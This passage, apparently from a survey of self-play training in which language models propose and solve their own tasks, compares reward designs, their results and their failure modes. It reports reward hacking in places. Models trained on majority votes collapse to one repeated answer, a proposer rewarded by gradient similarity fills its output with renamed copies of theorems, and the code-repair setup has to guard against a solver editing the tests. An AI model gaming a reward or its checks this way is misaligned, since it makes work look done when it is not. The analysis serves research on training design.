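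The model still learned less from votes than from true labels. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a single attempt on 500 MATH problems had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true labels. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true labels. With votes, the model mostly learned to give in a single attempt the answer it would already have given by majority. R-Zero's benchmark scores come from single attempts, so they would reflect this kind of gain in full.

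Wilson and colleagues used an existing collection of problems, and the majority answer was wrong on about 30% of the questions in their first batch, a smaller share than in R-Zero's third round. A proposer could also keep the effects of wrong labels from canceling out if it learned to write one kind of question on which the solver usually makes the same mistake, as with the three pairs. Those labels would push the solver in the same direction, and their effects would add up.

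### When the vote becomes the goal

A model graded against the majority vote of its own answers can always match the majority by giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found that models eventually learn to do this. They trained on existing maths problems with the answers withheld and used the current model's majority answer as the label. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true labels. With longer training it suddenly collapsed, and the model ended every response with the same answer. The collapse came sooner on DAPO, a difficult set of problems, than on an easier set.

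*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar result for small models. Of the model and subject combinations in the study, only a maths-specialised Qwen model training on maths stayed stable under prolonged majority voting. When a general model of the same size trained on science questions, its reward rose sharply and then its performance fell.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies.

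- They stopped training early, at the point where accuracy peaked on a small labelled set. One per cent of the training problems was enough to find that point.
- They took the labels from the original model and never updated them, which kept training stable at a similar level of accuracy.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. This delayed the collapse considerably, and accuracy came close to that of training with true labels on the whole collection.

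R-Zero partly follows the second remedy, since it fixes the labels at the start of each round's 15 solver steps. Its filter would also throw out every question if the solver began to answer them all alike. But its proposer works directly against the third remedy, because it is rewarded for finding harder questions. Old labels also have a drawback. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the frozen starting model, though nearly as accurate as fresh ones, produced far less of the update that true labels would have given.

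### RESTRAIN: counting every answer

RESTRAIN, by Yu and colleagues from Meta and several universities, still uses votes but does not assume that the most common answer is correct. It treats every distinct answer as a possible label and gives more weight to answers with more votes. In the example of the three pairs, the correct answer 15 would still earn some credit for its three votes. If even the most common answer has fewer than 3 votes out of 16, the system treats all the attempts as wrong and makes them less likely. Throughout training, it also gives more weight to questions that the original model answered more consistently.

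They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 problems from the DAPO collection with the answers withheld. The averages below come from their results on six tests, four in maths and two mainly in science.

| Training | Maths tests | Science tests | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| Plain majority vote | 40.0 | 46.5 | 42.2 |
| RESTRAIN | 46.1 | 60.6 | 51.0 |
| True labels | 49.0 | 56.2 | 51.4 |

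Overall, RESTRAIN came within half a point of training on true labels. In maths, the subject of the training problems, it was about three points behind, but it made up the difference in science. Yu and colleagues think true labels may encourage a model to overfit to maths. With OctoThinker 8B the gap was wider, at 35.8 against 39.6 for true labels.

Plain majority voting collapsed after about 50 steps in these runs, but RESTRAIN did not, mostly because of its weighted labels. Without them, the average fell to 37.5, slightly below the untrained model. The penalty for low agreement needed careful tuning, because doubling it from its best value reduced accuracy. With no penalty, the system ignored low-agreement questions, much as R-Zero's filter does at the bottom of its range, and the average was only about 42.

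These problems came from an existing collection. Yu and colleagues also tried 5,000 problems written by language models, which is closer to R-Zero's situation. With these problems, RESTRAIN scored 49.5, compared with 41.8 for plain voting and 53.0 with labels from a stronger version of the same model. But the problems were fixed in advance, so no proposer was targeting the solver's weak points.

### G-Zero: rewarding useful hints

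Votes need answers that can match, so they are no help with a cover letter or advice about a career. *G-Zero* (May 2026), from a team that again includes R-Zero's first author, replaces the vote with hints. The proposer writes a request and a short hint for answering it. The solver first responds without the hint, and the system then measures how much less probable that response becomes once the hint is in the prompt:

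δ = the average, over the tokens of the response, of log P(token without the hint) − log P(token with the hint)

An easy request or an uninformative hint should give a small δ, because the hint adds nothing the solver lacked. The proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and repeated requests. The solver then writes a second response with the hint visible. Through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, it learns to favour the hinted response even without the hint.

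The system trains the solver only on the half of the pairs with the lowest δ. A very high δ may mean that the hint revealed the answer, or that the hinted response is too unlike anything the solver would write. In the pairs kept after the first round, δ was around 0.05, so the hint made each token of the original response about 5% less probable on average.

δ measures whether a hint changes a response, and a misleading hint can do that too. The theoretical guarantee in the paper accordingly depends on the hinted response usually being better. The gains were small. After two rounds, the average of seven scores for chat, instruction-following and maths rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On the chat test alone, Llama improved from 24.12 to 27.86 while Qwen slipped from 8.94 to 8.47.

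### J-Zero: training the judge as well

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), from the Korean university KAIST and Google DeepMind, uses a third model as a judge, which scores each response between 0 and 1. The solver is trained to raise that score. The proposer's reward is higher when the solver's average score is lower, and it is reduced by a penalty for repetition like R-Zero's. The system selects the proposed tasks on which the judge's scores for the solver's responses vary most.

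A fixed judge eventually stops being useful because the solver improves until the judge can no longer distinguish its good responses from its bad ones. J-Zero therefore trains the judge too. Training the judge on its own scores would only reinforce its biases, so J-Zero uses pairs of responses and assumes which is better based on how each was produced. In some pairs, it ranks the solver's response above the proposer's, because only the solver is trained to answer. In others, it ranks a response that the models assembled from answers to smaller subtasks above one that the solver wrote in a single attempt.

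Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which preferred the solver's response to the proposer's in 87.9% of pairs in round one and about 66% later. The assembled responses won only 21.1% of their comparisons in round one, so most of those pairs trained the judge on the wrong preference. The win rate of assembled responses passed 50% in round four and later reached 70 to 80%.

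The overall results for Qwen3-4B-Base were as follows.

| Training | Tests with answer keys | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

J-Zero improved through all ten rounds, while Chu and colleagues' own runs of R-Zero and G-Zero peaked in round two. With a fixed judge, J-Zero improved about as fast for three rounds and then levelled off. J-Zero also beat R-Zero on maths alone, 51.20 to 48.36, although its judge had no answer key either.

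Results for the older systems depend heavily on who ran them. In the G-Zero paper, R-Zero lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's average on an instruction-following test from 52.8 to 48.0. In Chu and colleagues' runs from the same base model, R-Zero raised the average on that test from 54.7 to 59.1. The G-Zero team trained only a small set of added weights, which may explain part of the difference, but neither paper establishes the cause.

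J-Zero's claim to need no data also requires a qualification, because its judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, a model that other developers had already trained on a large collection of preferences between responses. The proposer and solver start from a plain base model.

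## How hard should a proposed task be?

Absolute Zero and R-Zero both reward the proposer according to the solver's results, but they aim at different levels of difficulty. Absolute Zero gives its largest reward when the solver succeeds in one of eight attempts, and R-Zero when half of the attempts agree on an answer. Researchers looked for a measure of useful difficulty long before language models could write tasks, and that work explains why neither system simply rewards the proposer for tasks the solver fails.

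### From surprise to progress

*Unsupervised Minimax* (Schmidhuber, 2019) reviews a line of such systems that began in 1990 with a pair of neural networks. A controller chose actions, and a world model predicted their results. The world model learned to reduce its prediction errors, while the controller received those same errors as its reward. The controller therefore learned to choose actions with surprising results, and an action stopped earning reward once the world model could predict its result.

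This rule fails when events are random. If the controller steers an agent towards a television showing white noise, the world model can never predict the next picture, so the reward never runs out. In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the rate at which the errors shrink instead of their size. Researchers now call this rate learning progress. It is zero for white noise, because the predictions never improve, and for a blank wall, because they are already perfect.

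In a 1997 version, two competing halves of one program designed small experiments together and bet on the results. They ran an experiment when their predictions differed, and the half that was wrong lost reward to the other. They had nothing to bet on when both could predict the result, and neither could reliably gain reward when the result was still too hard for both to predict.

*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) sets the strictest test. It searches for a new task and a modified solver at the same time, and accepts the pair only after showing that the old solver can't do the task, that the modified solver can, and that the modified solver can still do every earlier task. It favours pairs that it can describe briefly and check quickly, so it tends to find the simplest task that the solver can't yet do. For example, copying an input to the output counts as a new task only until the solver can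 do it. Rechecking old skills can take much of the search time. Applying this test to a language model would also require a training run for every candidate task.

Learning progress is easier to measure when the tasks come from a fixed list. The method in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) tracks the learner's score on each task and most often picks the tasks with the steepest learning curves. It ignores the sign of the slope, so it also returns to tasks the learner has begun to forget. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021) reports that an agent trained with this kind of curriculum discovered 82 items in the video game Minecraft.

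But slopes are noisy, and the noise can make the schedule choose the wrong tasks. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) examined a run of the teacher-student method on three increasingly difficult tasks that involved unlocking a door. Early on, the method spent 66% of the training on the two harder tasks while the agent still scored zero on the easiest. Around step 500,000, the method spent 90% of the training on the two easier tasks, which the agent had already learned.

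A proposer that writes new tasks faces a more basic problem, because a task that nobody has attempted before has no learning curve.

### Setting a task by doing it

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, got around this by having the proposer carry out each task before the solver tries it. Alice and Bob, two versions of one agent, take turns controlling the same body, such as a figure in a maze. Alice moves around, may switch a light or open a door, and then stops. In one variant, the maze resets and Bob has to reach the state Alice left. In the other, Bob starts where Alice stopped and has to restore the starting state.

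Both rewards depend on time. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, then:

Bob's reward = −γ × t_B

Alice's reward = γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)

The constant γ sets the scale. If Bob fails, t_B is the number of steps left in the episode after Alice's turn.

In the maze experiments, an episode lasted at most 80 steps and γ was 0.1. Suppose Alice finishes a task in 10 steps. If Bob also needs 10 steps, Alice earns 0, and if he needs 25, she earns 1.5. If Bob fails, t_B is 70 and Alice earns 6. If Alice's task takes 30 steps and Bob fails, t_B is only 50 and Alice earns 2. A task that takes Alice half of the episode or longer earns nothing even when Bob fails. Alice's best choice is therefore the quickest task that Bob can't yet do, which he is also likely to learn soon.

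In the variant where Bob repeats Alice's actions, Alice shows the task is possible by doing it first. The other variant needs an environment where actions can be undone. For a simulated car stuck in a valley, rolling down is far easier than climbing up, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues used only the repeating variant for this task.

Alice's tasks became harder as Bob improved. In one maze run, Alice at first touched none of the three objects, then one, and later two and three. An Alice that acted at random never touched more than one. In a corridor of 25 positions, random tasks helped Bob at first but later held him back, because he never had to make a long trip.

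Sukhbaatar and colleagues measured the benefit of practice by how many episodes of a separate target task the agent needed afterwards. They did not count the practice between Alice and Bob because it used no outside reward, so the reduction would look smaller if they had counted all of the computation. The reduction also depended on how closely the practice resembled the target task. When they changed how often the maze's light was off at the start, the benefit disappeared in settings where Bob mostly learned to leave the light in the wrong position.

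### Regret and impossible tasks

Alice can only set tasks by acting in an environment that already exists. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives the proposer control over the environment itself. In its system, PAIRED, an adversary builds a maze by choosing where to put the learner, the goal and the walls. Rewarding the adversary for the learner's failure would encourage it to wall in the goal, since that is the easiest way to make the learner fail.

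PAIRED adds a second learner, the antagonist, which tries the same maze. The adversary's reward is an estimate of the main learner's regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the learner's own:

regret ≈ antagonist's best score − main learner's average score

The figures below are invented, but they show how the two rewards differ when a faster route to the goal earns a higher score.

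| Maze | Antagonist's best score | Main learner's average score | Adversary's reward, regret | Adversary's reward, pure opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |
| Short detour | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Long, winding path | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the adversary is rewarded only for the learner's failure, it can always get the maximum reward by walling in the goal, however much the learner improves. If it is rewarded for regret, the gap between the antagonist's score and the main learner's, it gets nothing for a walled-in goal because the antagonist fails too. Regret also favours a short detour over a long path, since the antagonist scores higher on the easier maze. Once the main learner has mastered short detours, the adversary no longer gets a reward for them and has to build something harder.

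Dennis and colleagues trained learners with PAIRED, against pure opposition, or on random mazes. They tested them on mazes designed by people, with five training runs per method and ten trials per run. On a maze called Labyrinth, the PAIRED learners succeeded in 40% of trials, those trained against pure opposition in 10%, and those trained on random mazes in none. On a harder maze, the PAIRED learners succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none.

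A second experiment showed directly how pure opposition fails. An adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated one-legged robot, and the experimenters limited the adversary's strength for the first 300 rounds. When they removed the limit, the adversary trained only to oppose the robot made the task impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary, which gained no reward from making the task impossible, kept it solvable. POET, the earlier system of co-evolving environments, had dealt with the same danger by discarding environments outside limits that people set by hand.

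The accuracy of the regret estimate depends on how good the antagonist is. If both learners fail in a solvable maze, the adversary gets no reward for a task that might have been useful. *No Regrets* (2024) attributes much of the disappointing performance of later methods to poor estimates of this kind. In a simulated navigation task, the paper compared these methods with a simpler rule that prefers levels with a high p(1 − p), where p is the learner's success rate on the level. The simpler rule produced learners that did better on the hardest levels. The only method to match it scored levels by 1 − p and used only levels known to be solvable. Without that restriction, the same score performed poorly because it favoured unsolvable levels.

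Absolute Zero uses almost the same score. The best achievable score on a task with a correct answer is 1, so the solver's regret is 1 minus its solve rate. The proposer's reward equals this regret unless the solver never succeeds. Running the program shows that an answer exists, so the code executor replaces the antagonist.

### How much a task can teach

For right-or-wrong scores, a short calculation connects the solve rate to learning. Let p now be the solver's true chance of success on a task. Each attempt provides a push on the weights, in the direction that would make that attempt more likely. The change in the weights that raises p fastest is then proportional to:

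p(1 − p) × (average push from correct attempts − average push from incorrect attempts)

The first factor depends only on the task's solve rate, p. It peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. The second factor depends on how the good attempts differ from the bad ones, so it can differ between two tasks with the same solve rate.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which leaves √(p(1 − p)) as the first factor, in line with Bay and Yearick's formula. The signal therefore falls off more slowly on either side of p = 1/2 than it would without the division.

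If a model has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. GRPO leaves the model unchanged when all eight succeed or all eight fail.

| True solve rate | p(1 − p) | Chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
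| 0.10 or 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.99 |

When the solver's success rate p is between 0.25 and 0.75, nearly every group of attempts contains both successes and failures, and p(1 − p) is at least three quarters of its maximum. A proposer therefore gains little by hitting 0.5 exactly. Tasks with p near 0 or 1 are much worse, because the solver learns nothing from most groups.

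### One in eight or one in two?

By this measure, R-Zero's target is the better one. The table applies each system's formula to three solve rates.

| Solve rate | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 7/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

R-Zero's column assumes that the solver's most common answer is correct. If the solver gets a question right once in eight attempts and makes the same mistake in the other seven, R-Zero measures 7/8 agreement and treats the question as easy.

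The two targets are closer in practice than the table suggests, because eight attempts measure the solve rate only roughly. If a task's true solve rate is 1/8, the solver fails all eight attempts about a third of the time, and the proposer then receives 0. Absolute Zero's expected reward for a task with true solve rate p is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. This is 0.53 at p = 1/8 and 0.50 at p = 1/2, and it peaks at 0.65 when p is about 0.26. So although a measured solve rate of 1/8 gets the highest reward, the rule on average favours tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. That is at the edge of the range in which nearly every group gives a signal.

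Chae and colleagues replaced Absolute Zero's original reward with R-Zero's formula, and final validation accuracy fell by about 2 points. They concluded that R-Zero's gains must come from other parts of its design. The drop is weak evidence that one half is a worse target, since accuracy on single benchmarks can vary by as much between repeat runs of Absolute Zero. It is stronger evidence that one half is not much better, as expected from the flat middle of the p(1 − p) curve.

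Another reason to aim for a solve rate below one half is that the solver improves. Over training, a task at 0.25 moves into the most useful range and a task at 0.75 moves out of it, yet p(1 − p) gives both the same value. This matters most for a system that keeps old tasks and trains on them again, which Absolute Zero and R-Zero generally don't do.

### Tasks with the same solve rate

A reward based only on the solve rate scores the word-sorting puzzle and the program with forty trivial changes equally. *CompassPlay*, from September 2026, tries to distinguish them by the direction in which training on each would change the solver.

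The calculation uses gradients, which list how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect its error on a given solution. CompassPlay computes one gradient for a verified solution to the proposed task and another for solutions to a small set of reference problems that represent the skills the solver should learn. If the two gradients point the same way, a small training step on the proposed task should also reduce the error on the reference problems. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Tasks that the solver always or never gets right still earn no reward.

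The experiment used Absolute Zero's setup with the 7B Coder model and a reference set of 32 problems from MATH with worked solutions. The solver still trained only on programs. The table gives average scores on three coding tests and five maths tests over the last 50 of the 200 steps, with standard deviations where there were three runs.

| Version | Coding | Maths | GPU-hours for 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
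| Before training | 46.6 | 40.5 | – |
| Only the solver trained | 55.0 | 48.0 | 70 |
| Absolute Zero's reward | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 | 71 |
| CompassPlay's reward | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 | 95 |

Absolute Zero's difficulty reward added about 2 points in coding over a version that didn't train the proposer, and nothing in maths. CompassPlay added another 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in maths, but the maths scores varied so much between runs that the 2.7-point gain may be partly chance.

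The extra gradients also lengthened a training step from 163 seconds to 222, and a full run used about a third more GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). When each method had used 69 GPU-hours, CompassPlay led Absolute Zero's reward by 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in maths. CompassPlay also needs its 32 solved problems, which reintroduces a little human-written data.

A second experiment, which had no reference set, trained a proposer model to write theorems and a separate solver model to prove them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one, and the solver's proof of the first theorem served as the reference. The proposer soon learned to return the same theorem with the names changed, since a copy has nearly the same gradient as the original. By round 75, 96% of the eligible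 proposals were near-copies.

Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original reduced copying to below 0.5%. With this correction, CompassPlay proved as many theorems in 2,787 GPU-hours as training with the difficulty reward did in 4,652. By round 150, CompassPlay had proved 2,031 of the 3,323 target theorems, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward, so the benefit was mostly speed. Each figure comes from a single run.

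### Measuring the improvement itself

Training on proposed tasks directly measures how much they help, which a gradient can only predict. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues do this in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (2026) with SOAR, the method that comes closest to what PowerPlay required. According to *CompassPlay*, SOAR makes a copy of the solver, trains it briefly on a group of proposed problems, and tests it on hard reference problems that the original model could not solve. The system rewards the proposer with the gain in accuracy, then discards the copy.

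This reward measures the quantity that the others approximate, but it is coarse and takes a lot of compute. CompassPlay reimplemented it without public code. Each step took 16 short training runs and 17 rounds of testing, and it produced at most four different reward values for 256 problems, because every problem in a group of 64 receives the same one. A useful problem in a weak group therefore gets a lower reward than a useless problem in a strong group. Twenty steps took 109 GPU-hours, more than 200 steps of CompassPlay took.

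The solver trained this way scored 42.2 in coding and 33.2 in maths, below the untrained model. This is weak evidence about SOAR itself, because the team ran its version only once, for just 20 steps, and had to change the original recipe in five ways to fit it to a single model that plays both roles.

### Comparing the solver with something else

Other rewards compare two or more sets of answers to the same question. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) introduced Marvo, which is for models that answer questions about images using tools, such as code that enlarges part of a picture. The proposer writes a multiple-choice question about an image, and the solver answers it several times with the tools and several times without. The reward is the solver's accuracy with the tools minus its accuracy without them.

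The subtraction works much as it does in regret. A question gets no reward if it is easy without tools, or if the solver gets it wrong both with and without them. The second case should include many questions with a wrong answer key. After three rounds, a 7B model reached an overall score of 43.7, compared with 42.2 under R-Zero's reward and 36.6 before training. For a 4B model, the figures were 52.0, 51.4 and 47.9. The method requires a second set of attempts at every question while the proposer trains.

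The margin gives the highest possible reward, 1, to a question that the solver always answers correctly with tools and never without them. The solver learns nothing from such a question, because p(1 − p) is zero. Marvo filters these questions out before the solver trains, but the proposer still has an incentive to write them.

*Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) adds a term based on three solvers to a slightly altered form of R-Zero's reward. Selvendran and Zhang were concerned that R-Zero's reward depends on a single model. If that model always gives the same answer, the reward is zero, whether the question is easy or the model is consistently wrong. Two of the three solvers are the same trained Qwen3 4B model, one of them set to choose its words more randomly, and the third is a 3B Llama model. Each solver answers the question ten times, and the added term is the entropy,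 a measure of spread, of each solver's most common answer. It is 0 if all three answers agree, about 0.58 if two agree, and 1 if all three differ.

Suppose both Qwen solvers answer 90 every time and the Llama model answers 15 every time. R-Zero, which uses only the Qwen solver's answers, would give this question no reward. The new rule gives it about 0.62 because the solvers disagree. Here the disagreement exposes a mistake that both Qwen solvers make. It could as easily come from a mistake by the weaker Llama model or from a badly worded question, and the reward would be the same.

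After one round with the new reward, the solver scored 60.4 on MATH-500, compared with 59.2 for the R-Zero solver, a difference of six questions. It gained an average of 1.34 points over three sets of competition problems but lost 0.60 on the easier school problems of GSM8K. Training with the new reward took about three times as many GPU-hours. It isn't clear that the reward caused the gain on MATH-500, because the R-Zero solver had completed one round of training and the new solver had completed an additional round. Selvendran and Zhang did not test whether the solvers would keep disagreeing over several rounds.

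### Practising particular mistakes

A task's difficulty also doesn't show why the solver fails. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes DiagEvo, a September 2026 system that records the solver's errors and uses them to steer the proposer. DiagEvo keeps R-Zero's reward, with its target of one half, but the proposer's prompt now often names a mistake for the next question to provoke.

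After each round, a separate language model compares a failed attempt with one that reached the majority answer and looks for the first point where their reasoning differs. In one case the solver had to find x in log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3. The algebra gives two values, 3 + 2√3 and 3 − 2√3, but only the first is greater than 5, as the second logarithm requires. Only one attempt checked this, so the system recorded a failure to check which solutions are allowed.

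The proposer's prompts target frequent mistakes more often than rare ones, and some prompts leave the choice of subject open. A later question on the same weakness asked for the sum of the solutions to √(x + 6) = x. An early answer added 3 and −2 to get 1, while a later one noted that −2 doesn't satisfy the equation. The solver's agreement with itself on such questions rose from 48% to 66% and then 75%. Once agreement reaches 70%, the system marks a mistake as mastered and stops targeting it directly.

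With Qwen3-8B-Base, DiagEvo averaged 72.3% on five maths tests, 4.5 points above R-Zero, and 38.8% on four general reasoning tests, 2.6 points above. The DiagEvo figures are means of three runs. The diagnosis took 5.7% of the training time. Without the record, and with every question left open, the maths score was 2.8 points lower. A stricter filter on the questions accounted for another 1.4 points.

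The filter requires the most common answer to have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. This improves the labels, but the question about splitting six people into three pairs would still pass with the wrong answer, because five votes against three is a ratio of 1.67. The diagnosis would also go wrong, because it compares each attempt with the majority answer. It would treat the correct reasoning as the mistake and ask the proposer for more questions like this one.

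The system needs some outside help. The diagnosing model had 4 billion weights in the main experiments, and a version with 235 billion raised the maths score by only about a point. Wei and colleagues also used 600 labelled questions to choose the best checkpoint, which matters because the maths score rose for five rounds and then fell to 72.0 and 71.4 in the next two. Without the record, the score peaked at 69.5 in the third round.

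## What can check proposed tasks besides running a short program?

Absolute Zero's answer keys are reliable because the Python interpreter produces them, but this works only for questions about what a short program does. R-Zero can generate any question with a short answer, but many of its labels are wrong. Other systems use different sources of truth, such as a proof checker, a software project's tests or an encyclopedia article. The strongest of these settle the answer, while the weaker ones only make a wrong answer less likely.

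### Theorems and proofs

In Lean, the proposer writes a mathematical statement and the solver writes a proof. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved, so the system needs no answer key. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the statement may be false or the solver may have failed to find a proof.

Minimo (2024) starts from a model with random weights and the axioms of a subject such as arithmetic or group theory. It restricts the model's choice of symbols so that every statement is well formed, and trains the model to propose statements that are hard but provable. STP (2025) pairs a proposer, called a conjecturer, with a prover. *V-Zero* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes STP as repeatedly generating and filtering conjectures, which form the prover's curriculum.

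Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad without training a proposer. For the hardest problems, a language model writes a great many variants, and the prover trains on them until it can solve the original.

A proof shows that a statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant or that proving it is useful practice. A renamed theorem is as provable as the original, so CompassPlay's proposer could fill its output with near-copies.

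### Planning problems with an exact answer

Software can also compute the best answer to many planning problems. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses such software in a system called OPT-Zero. Its proposer writes a story, a mathematical formulation of the story, and code that solves it.

In one early example, a company makes two products and wants the highest profit. A unit of product A earns $5 and uses 2 units of raw material and 4 hours of labour. A unit of product B earns $4 and uses 3 units of material and 2 hours. The company has 120 units of material and 100 hours. Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, solves the formulation, and its result becomes the answer key. If the company can make half units, the answer is 7.5 of A and 35 of B, for a profit of $177.50.

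The solver receives only the story and has to write its own formulation and code. Answers within 1% of Gurobi's count as correct. The solver also earns partial credit for a formulation or program that runs but gives the wrong number.

Gurobi rejects a formulation that no plan can satisfy, or one that allows unlimited profit, but it doesn't check whether the formulation matches the story. Suppose the formulation allowed 110 hours of labour while the story allowed 100. Gurobi would give the best profit as $186.25, and a solver that followed the story would answer $177.50 and be marked wrong. Jiang and colleagues handle this indirectly. They prompt the proposer to put every number from the formulation into the story, and they discard any problem that the solver fails in all eight trial attempts. That filter should catch most mismatches, since the solver can't guess a number that isn't in the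 story.

The solver failed all eight attempts on 55.7% of the problems that Gurobi had accepted. Some of those problems may have had incorrect stories, and others may have been too hard.

Qwen3-8B-Base improved from 68.4% to 90.3% on 1,492 problems from six benchmarks. StepORLM, a model of the same size trained on 50,000 problems prepared with experts and GPT-4o, scored 90.4% overall, but on the benchmark of complex problems it scored 77.5% to the trained Qwen model's 58.6%. Gains were much smaller on a benchmark of industrial problems, where a 31-billion-weight Gemma model improved only from 8.9% to 11.7%.

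### Bugs in working software

A software project usually comes with tests, small programs that run parts of the code and compare the results with the expected ones. Tests can check a repair as well as a numerical answer can check a calculation. A proposer can create a repair task by breaking part of the code.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the tests of whole software projects as the check. One model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer receives a runnable copy of a project and has to work out for itself how to run the tests. It edits the code to introduce a bug, then weakens the tests so that they no longer catch it. The solver receives the broken project and the test changes that would expose the bug, with no English description of it, and has to make the full tests pass.

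Before the solver starts, the system checks that

- enough tests pass on the original project,
- enough of those tests fail once the bug is in place,
- some of the failing tests pass after the proposer weakens them, and
- undoing the change to any single file makes at least one failing test pass, so that every edited file contributes to the bug.

The system restores the important test files before scoring a repair, so the solver can't succeed by editing them. It also deletes the project's version history, where the solver could look up the correct code.

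The proposer's reward is −1 for an invalid bug, −0.8 for one that the solver always or never repairs, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise, where s is the solve rate. This is a stricter version of Absolute Zero's rule, and the reward turns negative once the solver repairs a bug more than about 56% of the time. When a repair fails, the system can use the solver's faulty patch as a new bug, which is closer to the mistakes programmers make by accident.

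Self-play raised the starting model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of issues from real software projects. Throughout training, the self-play model also outscored a version of the same model trained on issues and tests that people had written or selected. The benchmarks describe issues in English, which the model never practised on in self-play, so the gain didn't come from training on the test format.

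Tests can show that a bug exists without showing that it resembles one a programmer would run into. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, 2026) measured how much this matters. They trained a 7B Coder model on 900 short programming tasks, with one role editing a correct program and the other repairing it. They tested repairs on 127 other tasks, each with bugs from four sources: bugs written by people, bugs made by people editing a model's faulty program, and failed attempts at the task by two different language models.

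As intended, the proposer's bugs became harder for a fixed solver, and the solver got better at repairing bugs from a fixed proposer. But the solver's success rate on the benchmark rose early and then fell as the solver adapted to a kind of bug that only its proposer wrote. The drop was largest on bugs that people had helped create.

Choi and colleagues addressed this with 900 reference bugs from the same four sources, taken from the training tasks. The proposer earns extra reward when its edits resemble these bugs, and the solver sometimes practises on one. This raised the average repair rate by 7.0 points, or 24%, over ordinary self-play, which implies a rise from about 29% to 36%. Most of the gain was on bugs from language models, where the rate doubled. On bugs that people wrote or edited, the rate rose by 3.4 points, or about nine of 254 cases. People also had to write or edit half of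 the reference set, which partly defeats the purpose of self-play.

A repair can pass the tests and still be wrong in ways they don't cover. *SWE-growth* (2026), which describes another system that trains on inserted bugs, warns that passing tests does not guarantee that a repair is correct or secure, and calls for people to review repairs before use.

### Tasks that the proposer carries out first

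Many useful tasks have no test suite. If someone asks an assistant to make a playlist from the songs they liked, the result is a change in an app. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer makes that change itself, which shows that the task is possible, as Alice does in the maze.

The proposer explores a simulated environment, declares a task, carries it out, and then writes the final description. The system saves the state of the environment when the proposer finishes. The solver begins from the same starting point with only the description, and it succeeds if it leaves the environment in a state that matches the saved one.

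The proposer can also mark intermediate steps in a task, and the system saves the state at each one. If the solver fails the whole task, its reward is the fraction of these steps it reached. This helps on long tasks, where success can be rare. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all 16 attempts in a group fail about 85% of the time, and the solver then learns nothing from GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward. Reducing the chance that every attempt fails to below 5% would take 299 attempts per task. With partial credit, the solver can learn from a group of failures, as long as some attempts got further than others.

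Early in training, the proposer set simple tasks such as putting a spoon in a drawer. Later, it set tasks with more steps, such as cooling a plate in the fridge and returning it to the cabinet. In a music app, it set the task of creating a playlist and adding four named songs.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and everyday apps (AppWorld). The figures are the percentages of tasks completed by a 4B model in the first two columns and a 30B model in the third.

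| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
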